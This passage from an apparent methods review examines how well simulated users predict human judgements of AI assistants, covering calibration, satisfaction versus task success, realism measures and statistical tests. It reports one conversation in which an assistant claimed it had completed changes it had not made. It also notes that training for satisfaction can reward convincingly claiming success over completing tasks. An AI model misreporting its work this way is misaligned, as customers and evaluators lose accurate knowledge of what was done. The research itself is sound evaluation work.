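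The difference between the two American groups remained significant after Seshadri and colleagues accounted for age, education and experience with AI. It was widest among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1% and 33.4%, although only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English were in that age group. The differences between countries weren't significant. The researchers recruited White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, so they can't separate the effect of dialect from other differences between the groups.

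The two columns partly show the same finding. The simulated success rates are fixed at an average of 50%, so a group that succeeds 39.4% of the time must have a calibration error of at least about 10 points. One simulator can't match two groups whose success rates differ by 11 points. When Seshadri and colleagues told the simulated customer to use fewer polite phrases, its success rate fell from 50.0% to 46.7%. The calibration error fell by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English and rose by 2.4 points for speakers of Standard American English.

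People's own mistakes also lower the success rates measured with them. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with human users and 45 with simulated users, and blamed the user alone for 62.2% of the human failures and 40.0% of the simulated ones. Real customers also misread and forget things, so a developer shouldn't simply discard these failures. But the participants worked from a written description of somebody else's order, so they may have made mistakes that customers dealing with their own orders would not.

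### Errors on single questions

*ChatBench* is unusual in reporting both a correlation and an error in level for the same simulator. Participants used GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 8B to answer multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. The researchers trained a GPT-4o simulator on conversations from 60% of the questions and tested it on the rest. Only questions with at least five human answers counted, which left 132 for GPT-4o and 124 for Llama.

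The table compares people's accuracy on each question with three predictions. The error is the average distance between the two accuracies, in percentage points.

| Prediction | GPT-4o: correlation | GPT-4o: error | Llama: correlation | Llama: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant answering alone | 0.49 | 20 | 0.61 | 20 |
| Simulated user before training | 0.41 | 19 | 0.39 | 23 |
| Simulated user after training | 0.63 | 15 | 0.65 | 17 |

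Training improved both measures. Before training, the simulated user did no better overall than giving the assistant the full question with no conversation. Its main fault was that it didn't make the mistakes people make, and it reached 100% accuracy on far more questions than they did. Real users often left out information the assistant needed or asked a related but different question.

Some of a 15-point error comes from chance variation in the human data. If people using an assistant get a question right 70% of the time in the long run, the accuracy of a random group of five will differ from that figure by 17 points on average, so a perfect prediction of 70% would appear to be wrong by the same amount. Averages over many questions are much more precise, so the average signed difference between simulated and human accuracy would better show whether a simulator is too successful overall.

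*ChatBench* also shows why the size of a gap can matter even when the ranking is clear. GPT-4o was about 25 percentage points more accurate than Llama when the models answered alone, 9 points more accurate when people went straight to the assistant, and 5 points more accurate when people tried each question themselves first. A company deciding whether a small model that runs on a phone is good enough might choose differently if the gap were 5 points rather than 25.

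### Satisfied users whose task failed

All these comparisons treat people's results or ratings as the standard. Ratings may be a poor standard if people are happy with conversations that achieved nothing.

To test this, Bodhwani and colleagues gave 150 simulated customer-service conversations to three raters. The raters scored each conversation from 1 to 7 for satisfaction and four related qualities, without knowing whether the task had succeeded. The researchers showed them only the text a customer would see and asked them to judge how it felt to be served.

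The panel was satisfied (an average score of at least 5) with 40 conversations. The assistant had failed the task in 23 of these (57.5%), nearly the same rate as in the whole sample (86 of 150, or 57.3%). The panel's satisfaction therefore gave no information about whether the assistant had succeeded. The correlation between satisfaction and success was −0.147, not significantly different from zero.

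In one conversation, a customer asked to change all pending T-shirt orders to a particular color, size and material. The assistant said both changes were complete, and the panel gave it 5.5. One order was actually unchanged, but nothing in the visible text showed this.

The usual checks wouldn't have exposed the problem, because Claude Opus 4.8 would be an excellent rater by the standard of most validation studies. The three human raters agreed well with one another, and when the model acted as a fourth rater, its satisfaction scores correlated with theirs at 0.85, as high as the agreement between people.

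#### How far the result extends

With only forty satisfied conversations, the 95% confidence interval for the 57.5% runs from about 42% to 71%, so a moderate link between satisfaction and success remains possible. The sample was also unusual because it came from twelve versions of a single model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, four of which the researchers had deliberately damaged, for example by cutting conversations off after a few steps. One of these versions never completed a task, but the panel gave it an average of 4.6 because each reply read well until the conversation stopped.

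The raters also were not real customers. A real customer would discover the mistake when the parcel of T-shirts arrived, and might then give a very different rating.

Satisfaction does give some indication of success across different assistants. Bodhwani and colleagues had a language model rate satisfaction from the visible text of conversations with the 25 configurations in their ranking study. Of the conversations the model rated as satisfying, 32.7% had failed, compared with 40.2% of all conversations. The configurations' average satisfaction correlates with their success rates at ρ = 0.84, because weak models tend to be both unpleasant and unsuccessful.

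Despite that correlation, average satisfaction can rank a model above one that completes far more tasks. Qwen3-32B, at the higher of two temperature settings, completed 37% of its tasks and had an average satisfaction of 5.60. GPT-5.4, at the lower setting, completed 77% and had 5.56. With both measures on a scale from 0 to 1, satisfaction overstates Qwen's success by 0.40 and understates GPT-5.4's by 0.01.

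In the ranking study, Opus 4.8 did better than raters with less evidence. It could see the assistant's use of software tools as well as the text, and the task had failed in only 20.0% of the conversations it approved. Showing raters what happened outside the conversation is therefore part of the remedy.

#### Doubts about the measure of success

The automatic check can also be disputed. In the human conversations that Zhou and colleagues collected, participants judged the task successful in 70.6% of the cases that τ-bench counted as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it counted as successes.

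Some of these participants were probably mistaken, like the raters of the T-shirt conversation. Others may have been right, because the check accepts only one final state of the database, even when a different solution would also have satisfied the customer. The check also gives the same mark to a completed request and to a correct refusal under company policy, although customers experience the two very differently. An evaluator would have to read a sample of the disputed conversations before treating the disagreement as a failure of human judgement.

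### Outcomes in SimulatorArena

Dou and colleagues checked outcomes as well as ratings. In tutoring, they compared whether the real and simulated students reached the correct answer to the same problem. Let $a$ be the number of conversations where both were right, $w$ the number where both were wrong, and $d$ the number where only one was right. The F1 scores for correct and incorrect answers, and their average, called macro F1, are

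$$F_{\text{correct}}=\frac{2a}{2a+d},\qquad F_{\text{incorrect}}=\frac{2w}{2w+d},\qquad \text{macro }F_1=\frac{F_{\text{correct}}+F_{\text{incorrect}}}{2}.$$

Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for correct and incorrect answers, so a simulator cannot score well simply because most students answer correctly. The eleven simulators' macro F1 ranged from 0.609 for the reasoning baseline to 0.666 for the interaction-style profile. They matched correct answers (0.74 to 0.79) better than incorrect ones (0.46 to 0.58).

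About 66% of the real students were right, so a simulator that guessed at random with the same success rate would have a macro F1 of about 0.50. The simulators do not score far above that, but predicting a student's result from another real student's might not either. In 12 of the 34 pairs of people who worked on the same problem with the same assistant, one was right and the other wrong. If 66% of the answers across all 34 pairs were correct, predicting one person's result from the other's would give a macro F1 of about 0.61. With so few pairs, the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.8. The simulators' low scores may therefore reflect how unpredictable one student's answer is more than any fault in the simulators.

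Averages for whole assistants are less reassuring. The next table compares the human results with those from the later test of 18 assistants:

| Assistant | Correct answers, people | Correct answers, simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 medium | 78.8% | 51.0% |
| GPT-4o | 77.6% | 76.0% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 70.0% | 64.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 66.0% | 76.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 65.3% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.0% | 76.0% |
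| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.0% | 46.0% |

Simulated and human ratings put these seven assistants in the same order, but for the outcomes in the table ρ is −0.04. Leaving out Phi-3 medium, whose human figure excludes 17 single-turn conversations, raises it only to 0.21. Agreement on ratings therefore can't substitute for agreement on learning outcomes. The table doesn't prove that the simulator ranks outcomes badly, because each percentage has a standard error of 5 to 7 points and the problems differed.

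In document writing, the outcome is the finished text, which people rated. The simulators' Spearman correlations with those ratings were 0.57 to 0.90 across the nine assistants, 0.61 to 0.81 across the 27 cells, and only 0.13 to 0.32 for single documents. The profile containing only the user's preferences did best at the cell level. These ratings are still opinions, and no one checked whether the letters got a reply or the blog posts found readers.

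### When satisfaction is the right target

Bodhwani and colleagues accept that satisfaction is a valid measure of experience and recommend that developers check it alongside task success. For some assistants, satisfaction is nearly the whole purpose. When someone wants company or comfort, there is no correct final database state to check, so the person's own judgement is the best available evidence. The preferences PRISM-X collected are judgements of this kind.

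Satisfaction ratings can also reveal faults that raise scores on an outcome measure. If Phi-3 medium got its students to the right answer by revealing too much of the solution, their low ratings were a better measure of its tutoring than their correct answers.

The case for relying on satisfaction is especially weak when users can't see the result. A customer can judge whether an assistant was polite and clear, but not whether it issued the refund. The case is weaker still when developers train an assistant to raise its satisfaction score, because convincingly claiming success may be easier than completing the task.

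What a validation study has to check thus depends on the decision:

| Decision | What has to match | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the better of two assistants | Order | Pairs ordered correctly, by size of gap |
| Decide whether an improvement justifies its cost | Size of the gap | Error in the difference between assistants |
| Decide whether an assistant is good enough to launch | Level | Average error and calibration error |
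| Check that an assistant serves different groups equally well | Level within each group | Human results from each group |
| Confirm that refunds, bookings or repairs took place | Task success | Records outside the conversation |
| Improve tone, patience or companionship | Users' satisfaction | Ratings by the people who had the conversation |

Only the first row needs just a ranking, and even there the evaluator must decide what to rank the assistants by. If two assistants complete the same share of orders, a shop could reasonably prefer the one customers like better. But if one completes 77% and the other 37%, a difference of 0.04 points in satisfaction shouldn't decide the choice.

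## Whether a more human-like simulator ranks assistants better

A simulator's realism is easier to check than its agreement with real users about assistants, because checking realism requires only real users' messages, not their ratings of several assistants. Checking realism would be enough if a simulator that writes like a person also ranked assistants the way people do.

A simulator that perfectly resembled real users would produce the same ranking of assistants as they would. If each possible next message were as likely to come from the simulator as from a real user, at every point in every conversation with every assistant, simulated and real conversations would be statistically identical. The same rater would then give each assistant the same average score in both.

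A simulated user that resembles real people more closely does not necessarily rank assistants more accurately. One that is far too polite may raise every assistant's score equally, which leaves the ranking unchanged. Another may write exactly like a customer but forgive one assistant's mistakes, which can move that assistant to the top.

### Similarity scores in SimulatorArena

Dou and colleagues had GPT-4o rate, from 1 to 5, how similar simulated users' messages were to real users' in writing style and interaction style. GPT-4o also served as the judge in a Turing test, in which it read one conversation with a real user and one with a simulated user and had to pick the real one. The researchers ran each test twice with the order swapped.

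They report how far the judge's accuracy was from the 50% expected from guessing, so a result of 5 points could mean the judge was right 55% or 45% of the time. The next table shows how this distance and the agreement with human ratings across the 27 cells changed when they added length control to five simulators.

| Simulator | Tutoring: points from chance | Tutoring: Spearman's ρ | Writing: points from chance | Writing: Spearman's ρ |
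|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, no profile | 12.8 → 12.1 | 0.607 → 0.657 | 38.0 → 10.6 | 0.545 → 0.707 |
| Knowledge or preferences | 19.6 → 14.7 | 0.700 → 0.631 | 37.3 → 16.7 | 0.613 → 0.700 |
| Writing style | 22.6 → 5.1 | 0.623 → 0.625 | 40.6 → 13.6 | 0.583 → 0.619 |
| Interaction style | 14.5 → 11.3 | 0.774 → 0.753 | 24.3 → 6.8 | 0.605 → 0.642 |
| Full profile | 15.6 → 13.6 | 0.647 → 0.744 | 31.8 → 11.4 | 0.704 → 0.637 |

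Length control made the simulated users harder to identify in all ten comparisons but raised agreement with human ratings in only seven. The clearest mismatch was in tutoring, where length control made the writing-style profile the hardest simulator to tell from people in either task but hardly changed its agreement. The interaction-style profile without length control was much easier to identify, at 14.5 points from chance, and had the highest agreement.

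Dou and colleagues suggest that current assistants handle varied grammar and spelling well, so imitating a student's typing has little effect on the tutor. How often the student asks for clarification or accepts a correction affects the whole lesson. Leakage through the profiles may also partly explain the interaction-style profile's lead.

The tutoring example alone would exaggerate the problem, so the next table gives the rank correlation across all eleven simulators between each similarity measure and agreement with human ratings.

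| Similarity measure | Tutoring | Document writing |
|---|---|---|
| Writing style, 1–5 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Interaction style, 1–5 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| Turing test, closeness to chance | 0.25 | 0.69 |

All six correlations are positive, so the more human-like simulators tended to agree better with people. With eleven simulators, though, a correlation has to exceed about 0.6 to be unlikely to arise by chance, and only the correlation for the Turing test in document writing does.

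Message length probably explains much of that result. The five simulators with length control were the hardest to identify in document writing, and their agreement averaged 0.66, compared with 0.55 for the other six. Without length control or a profile, the simulator with reasoning wrote 124 words per message, while people wrote 33. Correcting message length improves a simulator, but a developer could find this fault by counting words.

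### Realism and ranking in search

In *SimEval-IR*, Zerhoudi directly measured how the realism of simulated search engine users relates to how well they rank search systems. The simulators only chose which results to click and held no conversations. Zerhoudi tested each of four simulators six times on each of two collections of real search sessions, giving 48 cases. For each case, Zerhoudi compared the simulated clicks with real ones, then calculated Kendall's τ between the simulator's ranking of ten artificial search systems and a ranking based on relevance judgments.

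A common test of realism is to train a classifier to separate real sessions from simulated ones. The usual measure of its success is the AUC, the probability that it rates a random simulated session as more likely to be simulated than a random real one. An AUC of 0.5 means it can't tell them apart, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. The table gives the results of one repetition on sessions from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) and from the search engine AOL.

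| How the simulator clicks | TREC: AUC | TREC: τ | AOL: AUC | AOL: τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By position and relevance | 0.577 | 0.778 | 0.910 | 0.822 |
| Same, but may stop once satisfied | 0.768 | 0.822 | 0.822 | 1.000 |
| Looks deeper, in the style of a language model | 0.804 | 0.956 | 0.896 | 0.956 |
| By position alone | 0.747 | −0.067 | 0.919 | 0.067 |

On the AOL data, the classifier detected the simulators in the first and last rows about equally well. But the first ordered 41 of the 45 pairs of systems correctly, while the last ordered only 24, about as many as by guessing. On the TREC data, the simulator that looks deeper was the easiest to detect but made only one mistake in ranking the systems.

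Over all 48 cases, the classifier's results had almost no relation to ranking agreement (r = 0.09). The difference between real and simulated users in how far down the page they clicked was a better predictor. It had a correlation of −0.43 with τ, so simulators with less realistic click positions tended to rank systems worse, but it accounts for only about 18% of the variation in τ.

Even that figure is less certain than it would be with 48 independent cases, because these are repetitions of four simulators. One of the four ignores relevance and can't rank systems at all, so each correlation depends heavily on how realistic that simulator looks. The results also differ between the two collections. Click position had a correlation of −0.75 with τ on the AOL data, but no measure of distance from real behavior correlated significantly with τ on the TREC data alone. Zerhoudi attributes this to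 the small TREC samples of only about 200 sessions each.

### Closing the gap in AutoSim

A stronger test is to make one simulator more realistic and see whether its rankings improve. Zerhoudi and colleagues did this with AutoSim, a simulated search user. With its default prompt, AutoSim wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users, and a classifier distinguished its messages from theirs with an AUC of 0.88. None of the prompts they tried lowered the AUC much below 0.85.

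They then trained a small model on real users' messages. In each further round, the model wrote several versions of a message, and the researchers trained it on the ones a classifier scored as most human. The AUC fell to about 0.45 after the initial training on real messages and was still about that after the further rounds.

Three people also tried to spot the simulated user in 30 pairs of dialogues. Each identified the default version 28 to 30 times but the trained one only 4 to 11 times, when guessing would give about 15. Guessing is unlikely to produce as few as 4 correct answers, so at least one annotator apparently saw a difference but took the simulated user for the real one.

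Despite this large gain in realism, AutoSim's ranking of search systems didn't change. A separate language model produces the ranking by judging the passages that each system retrieves for a fixed set of queries, and the training didn't change that model. The result therefore doesn't show whether realism affects ranking. A fair test would send the trained simulator's own queries to all twelve systems and rank them by the results.

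The researchers did send the simulators' queries to one system. They scored the results with nDCG, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant passages appear nearer the top of the list. On 116 turns from the 2024 data, real users' queries averaged 0.016. The table shows how far each simulator's average exceeded that.

| Source of the query | Words per query | Overestimate of nDCG |
|---|---|---|
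| Default prompt | 28 | 0.136 |
| Default query cut to a realistic length | 11 | 0.071 |
| Prompt asking for short messages | 9 | 0.087 |
| Trained model | 12 | 0.014 |

Realism clearly helped here, and matching the length of real queries wasn't enough. On most turns, real users found nothing relevant, but on those same turns the default simulator's query found a relevant passage 57% of the time, compared with 14% for the trained model's query. A developer using the default simulator could have launched a system that failed most of its users. On an easier set of 41 turns from 2023, however, none of the simulators had a detectable bias.

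These results cover only one system's scores. Long, explicit queries might help a system that handles context badly more than one that handles it well, which could change how the two rank, but this experiment didn't test that.

### Ten deliberate faults

Researchers can also test measures of realism by damaging a simulator on purpose. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues took real sessions in which people and assistants made things such as apps, games and images. A language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, replayed each user's part from a written profile. The researchers then repeated each replay with the same opening message, files and assistant, but added one of ten faults to the simulator.

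They tested whether three existing sets of measures could detect the faults in the replays. SimulatorArena's measures cover similarity to the real user and ratings of the assistant. VISTA, a toolkit for building simulated users, measures consistency with the user's profile, knowledge and goal. *SWE-Together* measures how many of the original user's requests the simulator makes and whether it adds others. A set counted as detecting a fault if at least one of its measures scored the faulty replays lower, with a 95% interval for the drop that excluded zero.

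| Fault in the simulated user | SimulatorArena | VISTA | SWE-Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favors one assistant and excuses its errors | missed | missed | missed |
| Stays dissatisfied whatever the assistant does | found | found | found |
| Approves broken or incomplete work | found | missed | missed |
| Stops too early | missed | missed | found |
| States all requirements in the first two messages | found | found | found |
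| Pursues a different goal | missed | found | missed |
| Drops firm requirements | missed | missed | found |
| Writes in a different style | found | missed | found |
| Changes language after the first message | found | found | missed |
| Diagnoses bugs and proposes fixes | found | found | found |
| **Faults found** | **6** | **5** | **6** |

Zhou and colleagues' measures detected all ten faults. The measures combine agreement with a reference ranking of assistants, resemblance to users as a population, and faithfulness to the individual user. But Zhou and colleagues designed both the faults and the measures. They also used eight main measures, while VISTA has three, and a fault counted as found if any one measure detected it.

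#### Favoritism toward one assistant

Favoritism matters most for ranking, but none of the three existing sets detected it. The evidence is closer than the labels "found" and "missed" suggest. When the simulator favored one assistant, Kendall's τ with the reference ranking fell by 0.04 on Zhou and colleagues' measure, with an interval of 0.02 to 0.08. It fell by 0.03 with SimulatorArena's assistant ratings, but that interval just included zero. Both drops are small because favoritism affects only one assistant.

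A second test separates the measures more clearly. The researchers took many random samples of replays and counted how often each measure scored an unbiased sample above a biased one. When every replay of the favored assistant was biased, their ranking measure did so 99% of the time, compared with only 64% for the best existing measure. When just one in ten of those replays was biased, even their ranking measure did so only 55% of the time, close to guessing.

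The biased simulator scored higher on some measures of realism. One compares how often real and simulated users report bugs, request changes or tell the assistant to continue. On that measure, the unbiased simulator was more realistic in only 13% of the samples, so a developer who relied on this measure to choose between the two would usually have picked the simulator that favored an assistant.

#### Faults that look realistic

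Ending sessions too early had a similar effect. The ordinary simulator wrote more messages per session than real users did, so shorter sessions were more realistic in length and mix of actions. But they also gave the simulated user fewer chances to inspect the work and ask for corrections.

One measure seems well suited to catching a user who approves broken work. It compares how much more often users react negatively after the assistant makes an error:

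$$\Delta = \Pr(\text{negative}\mid\text{error}) - \Pr(\text{negative}\mid\text{no error}).$$

The probabilities include only clearly positive or negative reactions, and a simulator scores well if its $\Delta$ is close to that of real users. But simulated users instructed to accept broken work scored better than ordinary simulated users in 88% of the samples, possibly because the measure counts technical errors such as failed commands, which many users never see. Another of the researchers' measures, the mix of actions, detected the acceptance of broken work when all the replays had this fault. None of their measures of resemblance to the user population detected it when only a tenth to a half of the replays had it.

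People didn't notice most of the faults either. When raters had to pick the faulty replay from a pair, they were right 56% of the time, counting "unsure" as half right. They scored 53% on replays with favoritism and 51% on replays where the user debugged the assistant's code. Raters scored only 68% even when the simulated user had changed language, so the task itself may have been confusing.

### Six simulators on 351 sessions

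Zhou and colleagues then compared six simulators on 351 real sessions, using nine assistants for the ranking. Three simulators use the researchers' own profiles with different language models. The other three follow the published methods of SimulatorArena and τ²-bench, or use MIMESIS-9B, a model trained to simulate users. All scores in the table run from 0 to 100.

| Simulator | Ranking agreement | Resemblance to the population | Faithfulness to the individual | Overall |
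|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own profiles, Claude Sonnet 5 | 47 | 87 | 83 | 70 |
| SimulatorArena, GPT-5 mini | 57 | 79 | 74 | 69 |
| Own profiles, Terra | 42 | 73 | 84 | 64 |
| Own profiles, Luna | 40 | 72 | 78 | 61 |
| τ²-bench, GPT-4.1 | 33 | 82 | 74 | 59 |
| MIMESIS-9B | 27 | 82 | 61 | 51 |

SimulatorArena's method agreed best with the reference ranking, although Sonnet 5 resembled real users more closely on both measures. Across the six simulators, agreement with the reference ranking has a rank correlation of −0.04 with resemblance to the population and 0.5 with faithfulness to the individual. Six simulators are too few to distinguish the 0.5 from zero.

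The lead of SimulatorArena's method is also uncertain. Its Kendall's τ was 0.67, compared with 0.44 for Sonnet 5, which means it put four more pairs of assistants in the right order. For random rankings of nine assistants, τ has a standard deviation of 0.27, so this difference is weak evidence that one method is better. The ranking score also includes how well a simulator reproduces the sizes of the gaps between assistants, and Sonnet 5 did slightly better on that part, at about 50 compared with 47.

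Shared labelling errors may also inflate the agreement, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled both the real reactions behind the reference ranking and the simulated ones. The simulators differ in their language models as well as their instructions, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of realism.

Faithfulness to one individual is hard to define when the assistant changes. In one session, a person who wanted to start a YouTube channel liked the assistant's idea of alternate history. In the replay, the simulated user chose internet mysteries instead. Zhou and colleagues' judge rated this as a major departure from the user's goal, while VISTA and *SWE-Together* gave the simulated user full marks for keeping to that goal. The real person might also have chosen another topic if a different assistant had made different suggestions.

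### Reacting to a bad assistant

To rank assistants, a simulator needs to respond to differences in quality as people do, even if its messages are recognizably artificial. *ConvApparel* (Meshi and Goldman, 2026) describes a test of this, using a dataset of more than 4,000 conversations in which people shopped for clothes with an AI assistant. Without telling the participants, the researchers randomly assigned them either a helpful assistant or one designed to misread their requests and search badly. Afterwards, participants reported how satisfied and frustrated they had felt at each turn.

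The researchers gave some simulators only conversations with the good assistant to learn from, then had them talk to the bad one. They call this counterfactual validation. With $M$ as average satisfaction, real users $U$ and simulated users $U^*$, it compares two differences:

$$M(A_{\text{good}},U)-M(A_{\text{bad}},U) \quad\text{and}\quad M(A_{\text{good}},U^*)-M(A_{\text{bad}},U^*).$$

A simulator that is equally overgenerous to both assistants passes. One that is patient with everybody fails, however natural its messages sound.

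The researchers tested three simulators based on Google's Gemini models, each in 300 conversations with the good assistant and 300 with the bad one. The first had only a prompt describing how to behave. The second also received similar human conversations as examples at every turn. They trained the third on the human conversations.

The simulator with only a prompt stayed polite and patient with the bad assistant. The two that had learned from human conversations reacted in the right direction, becoming noticeably more frustrated and rejecting more recommendations, although they had never seen anyone deal with a bad assistant. Yet in a test of general realism, a classifier identified nearly all the simulated conversations as artificial, including those of the trained model, whose grammar was too good and turn-taking too regular.

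Because the researchers deliberately made one assistant bad, the test can rule out a simulator that can't detect terrible service, but a simulator that passes may still be unable to tell two good shopping assistants apart. Meshi and Goldman also don't report whether the simulators ranked a larger set of assistants as people did.

### What resemblance can diagnose

Ranking agreement alone doesn't help a developer much in improving a simulator. A τ of 0.44 doesn't show whether the simulated users were too patient, gave away too much or wanted the wrong thing, but measures of resemblance can. When Zhou and colleagues used Terra as the simulated user, its messages contained code 3.46 times as often as real users' messages did. In one session, a real user complained that a game overlay was "just like not updating", while Terra told the assistant which function calls to correct. Such help could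 hide the difference between an assistant that can find its own bugs and one that can't, so it is worth fixing even if the simulator ranks the current assistants correctly.

Such faults can also show up in tests with a single assistant, because every conversation provides evidence about how the simulated user behaves. Measuring ranking agreement requires human verdicts on many assistants, and with nine assistants it may not reveal even a serious fault.

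The most useful measures track behavior that can change an assistant's score: when users reveal their requirements, what they reject, how much of the work they do themselves and when they give up. A classifier's overall label of "human" or "simulated" mixes these behaviors with punctuation and politeness. Developers should also compare behavior separately for each assistant, because the average can look realistic even when simulated users are too harsh with one assistant and too lenient with another.

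A simulator's resemblance to real users can't replace a comparison with people's judgements of several assistants. Favoritism raised some realism scores while making the ranking worse, and raters reading the transcripts barely noticed it. Developers choosing between simulators should give priority to human judgements where they are available, and use the realism measures to find out what went wrong.

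## Choosing a simulator and using it on new assistants

Developers who have human ratings can test several simulators against them and keep the one that agrees best. In SimulatorArena's tutoring task, the simulator with reasoning but no profile had a Spearman correlation of 0.607 with human ratings across the 27 cells, and the one with the interaction-style profile had 0.774. The 95% intervals are about 0.28 to 0.81 and 0.55 to 0.89, using the common adjustment for ranks and treating the cells as independent. The intervals overlap, but the simulator with the profile could still be reliably better.

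### Comparing two simulators on the same human ratings

Both correlations use the same human ratings, so they share some of their errors. If the participants who happened to get one assistant were unusually harsh, their ratings may lower both correlations. Such shared errors largely cancel when one correlation is subtracted from the other:

$$\operatorname{Var}(r_1-r_2)=\operatorname{Var}(r_1)+\operatorname{Var}(r_2)-2\operatorname{Cov}(r_1,r_2).$$

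Comparing two separate intervals or two separate significance tests ignores the last term. *A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used for NLG Systems* (2020), a review of automatic scores for generated text, gives the example of two scores that correlate at 0.70 and 0.72 with 500 human judgements. A p-value for each correlation can show that it differs from zero, but not that 0.72 is better than 0.70. *Are alternative variables in a set differently associated with a target variable?*, a comparison of statistical tests for this situation, calls comparing separate tests "malpractice".

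Williams' test compares the two correlations directly. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the simulators' correlations with people, $r_{12}$ their correlation with each other, $\bar r$ the average of $r_1$ and $r_2$, and $n$ the number of data points. The test statistic is

$$t=(r_1-r_2)\sqrt{\frac{(n-1)(1+r_{12})}{2K\frac{n-1}{n-3}+\bar r^2(1-r_{12})^3}},$$

$$K=1-r_1^2-r_2^2-r_{12}^2+2r_1r_2r_{12}.$$

*Do Language Models Enjoy Their Own Stories?* (2024) explains that $t$ follows Student's t-distribution with $n-3$ degrees of freedom. The test can detect smaller differences when the two simulators agree more closely with each other.

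In EIBench, for example, the two simulators' rankings correlated with people's at 0.82 and 0.70, and the separate intervals for these correlations overlap widely. But the simulators' rankings also correlate with each other at 0.93. Williams' test, which accounts for this, gives a p-value of about 0.08 with 14 models. This is stronger evidence for the first simulator than the overlap suggests, though the p-value is still above the usual 5% threshold.

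Dou and colleagues compared the reasoning baseline with the best profile on four results. They used Williams' test for the interaction ratings in each task and the ratings of finished documents, and McNemar's test for correct answers in tutoring. All four differences were significant, three at p < 0.01 and one at p < 0.05.

#### Williams' test with 27 cells from nine assistants

Williams' test assumes independent data points, but each assistant supplies three of the 27 cells. The next table applies the formula to 0.774 and 0.607, first with $n = 27$ and then with $n = 9$. The right answer lies between the two columns.

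| Correlation between the two simulators | p-value, 27 points | p-value, 9 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.49 |
| 0.7 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.006 | 0.18 |

With nine points, the difference isn't significant in any row. A confidence interval for the difference leads to the same conclusion. *cocor* (Diedenhofen and Musch, 2015) describes free software that calculates this interval by Zou's method. If the simulators correlate at 0.9, the interval is 0.04 to 0.40 for 27 points and −0.19 to 0.75 for nine, which includes zero.

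The test was also designed for Pearson's r with normally distributed scores. The same two simulators are closer on Pearson's r, at 0.627 and 0.720. Even with 27 independent points, this difference would be significant only if the simulators correlated with each other at about 0.95.

A permutation test can preserve the grouping of scores by assistant. Deutsch and colleagues describe a version that swaps all of a system's scores between two metrics at once. For SimulatorArena, an evaluator would swap either all three of an assistant's cells or none of them. With nine assistants, there are only 512 combinations, so a computer can try them all.

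#### McNemar's test for right and wrong answers

For correct answers, McNemar's test compares two simulators on how often the simulated student got the same result as the real one. It uses only the conversations where exactly one simulator matched the real student. If the simulators are equally good, either one is equally likely to be the match in each of these conversations.

The published F1 scores allow a rough check of the result in SimulatorArena. If they cover all 427 conversations, the reasoning baseline matched the real student in about 67% of them and the interaction-style profile in about 69%, a difference of ten conversations. This difference would be significant under McNemar's test only if there were no more than about 20 conversations where one simulator matched the student and the other didn't, for example 15 where only the profile matched and 5 where only the baseline did.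 There were probably many more, because each simulator's conversations were generated separately, so the difference is probably not significant.

One possible explanation is that the test compared how often the two simulators' students were right. Those rates are further apart, at about 73% for the baseline and 61% for the profile, while the rate for real students is 66%. But a significant difference between the two simulators wouldn't show that the profile matches individual students better.

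### The best of eleven

The interaction-style profile also ranked first among eleven simulators on the same data that produced its 0.774. The highest of several measured correlations is usually partly due to luck, even if one simulator really is the best.

A calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose all eleven simulators have a true correlation of 0.65 with people. On the Fisher scale, the chance error of a correlation over 27 independent points has a standard deviation of $\sigma = 1/\sqrt{24} \approx 0.204$. The largest of eleven independent normal values is on average 1.59 standard deviations above the mean. The simulators share part of their error, so the expected gain is

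$$1.59\,\sigma\sqrt{1-c},$$

where $c$ is the correlation between their errors. If the simulators' scores correlate with one another at 0.8, $c$ is about 0.68 and the gain is 0.18 on the Fisher scale. This raises the winner's measured correlation from 0.65 to about 0.74, although it is no better than the others. The next table gives the expected gain for other cases.

| Correlation between simulators | Expected gain, 27 points | Expected gain, 9 points |
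|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.13 |

In SimulatorArena, the eleven tutoring correlations average 0.665, and the winner's is 0.11 higher. Luck alone could produce a lead of about this size. The winner leads the reasoning baseline by more, 0.167. Equally good simulators that correlate at 0.8 would produce a lead that large in about 13% of studies with 27 independent points, and in more than half if the cells held only as much information as nine independent points.

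The three best tutoring simulators all include interaction style, with correlations of 0.774, 0.753 and 0.744, which is some evidence that the profile's lead isn't all luck. But the full profile without length control also includes interaction style, and it reached only 0.647.

#### The best of five models

Dou and colleagues then kept the best profile for each task and changed the language model that played the user. The table gives Spearman correlations across the 27 cells, except for tutoring answers, where it gives macro F1.

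| What is compared | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutoring ratings | 0.774 | 0.727 | 0.721 | 0.646 | 0.718 |
| Tutoring answers | 0.666 | 0.647 | 0.690 | 0.655 | 0.652 |
| Writing interaction | 0.704 | 0.736 | 0.600 | 0.707 | 0.640 |
| Finished documents | 0.807 | 0.798 | 0.730 | 0.762 | 0.671 |

They chose GPT-4o for tutoring and Gemini 2.0 Flash for document writing. Each is nearly 0.06 above the average of the five models on interaction ratings, but the best of five equally good models would typically lead by about that much by chance. The choice also depends on the measure, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched students' answers best.

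GPT-4o had an advantage in tutoring because the researchers had chosen the profile using GPT-4o's results. The other four models are a fairer test, and their average correlation of 0.70 may be a better estimate of what the profile achieves than 0.774. All four correlations are also above the baseline's 0.607, but they rely on the same human ratings, so any chance variation in those ratings would affect all of them.

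#### Choosing on some assistants and testing on others

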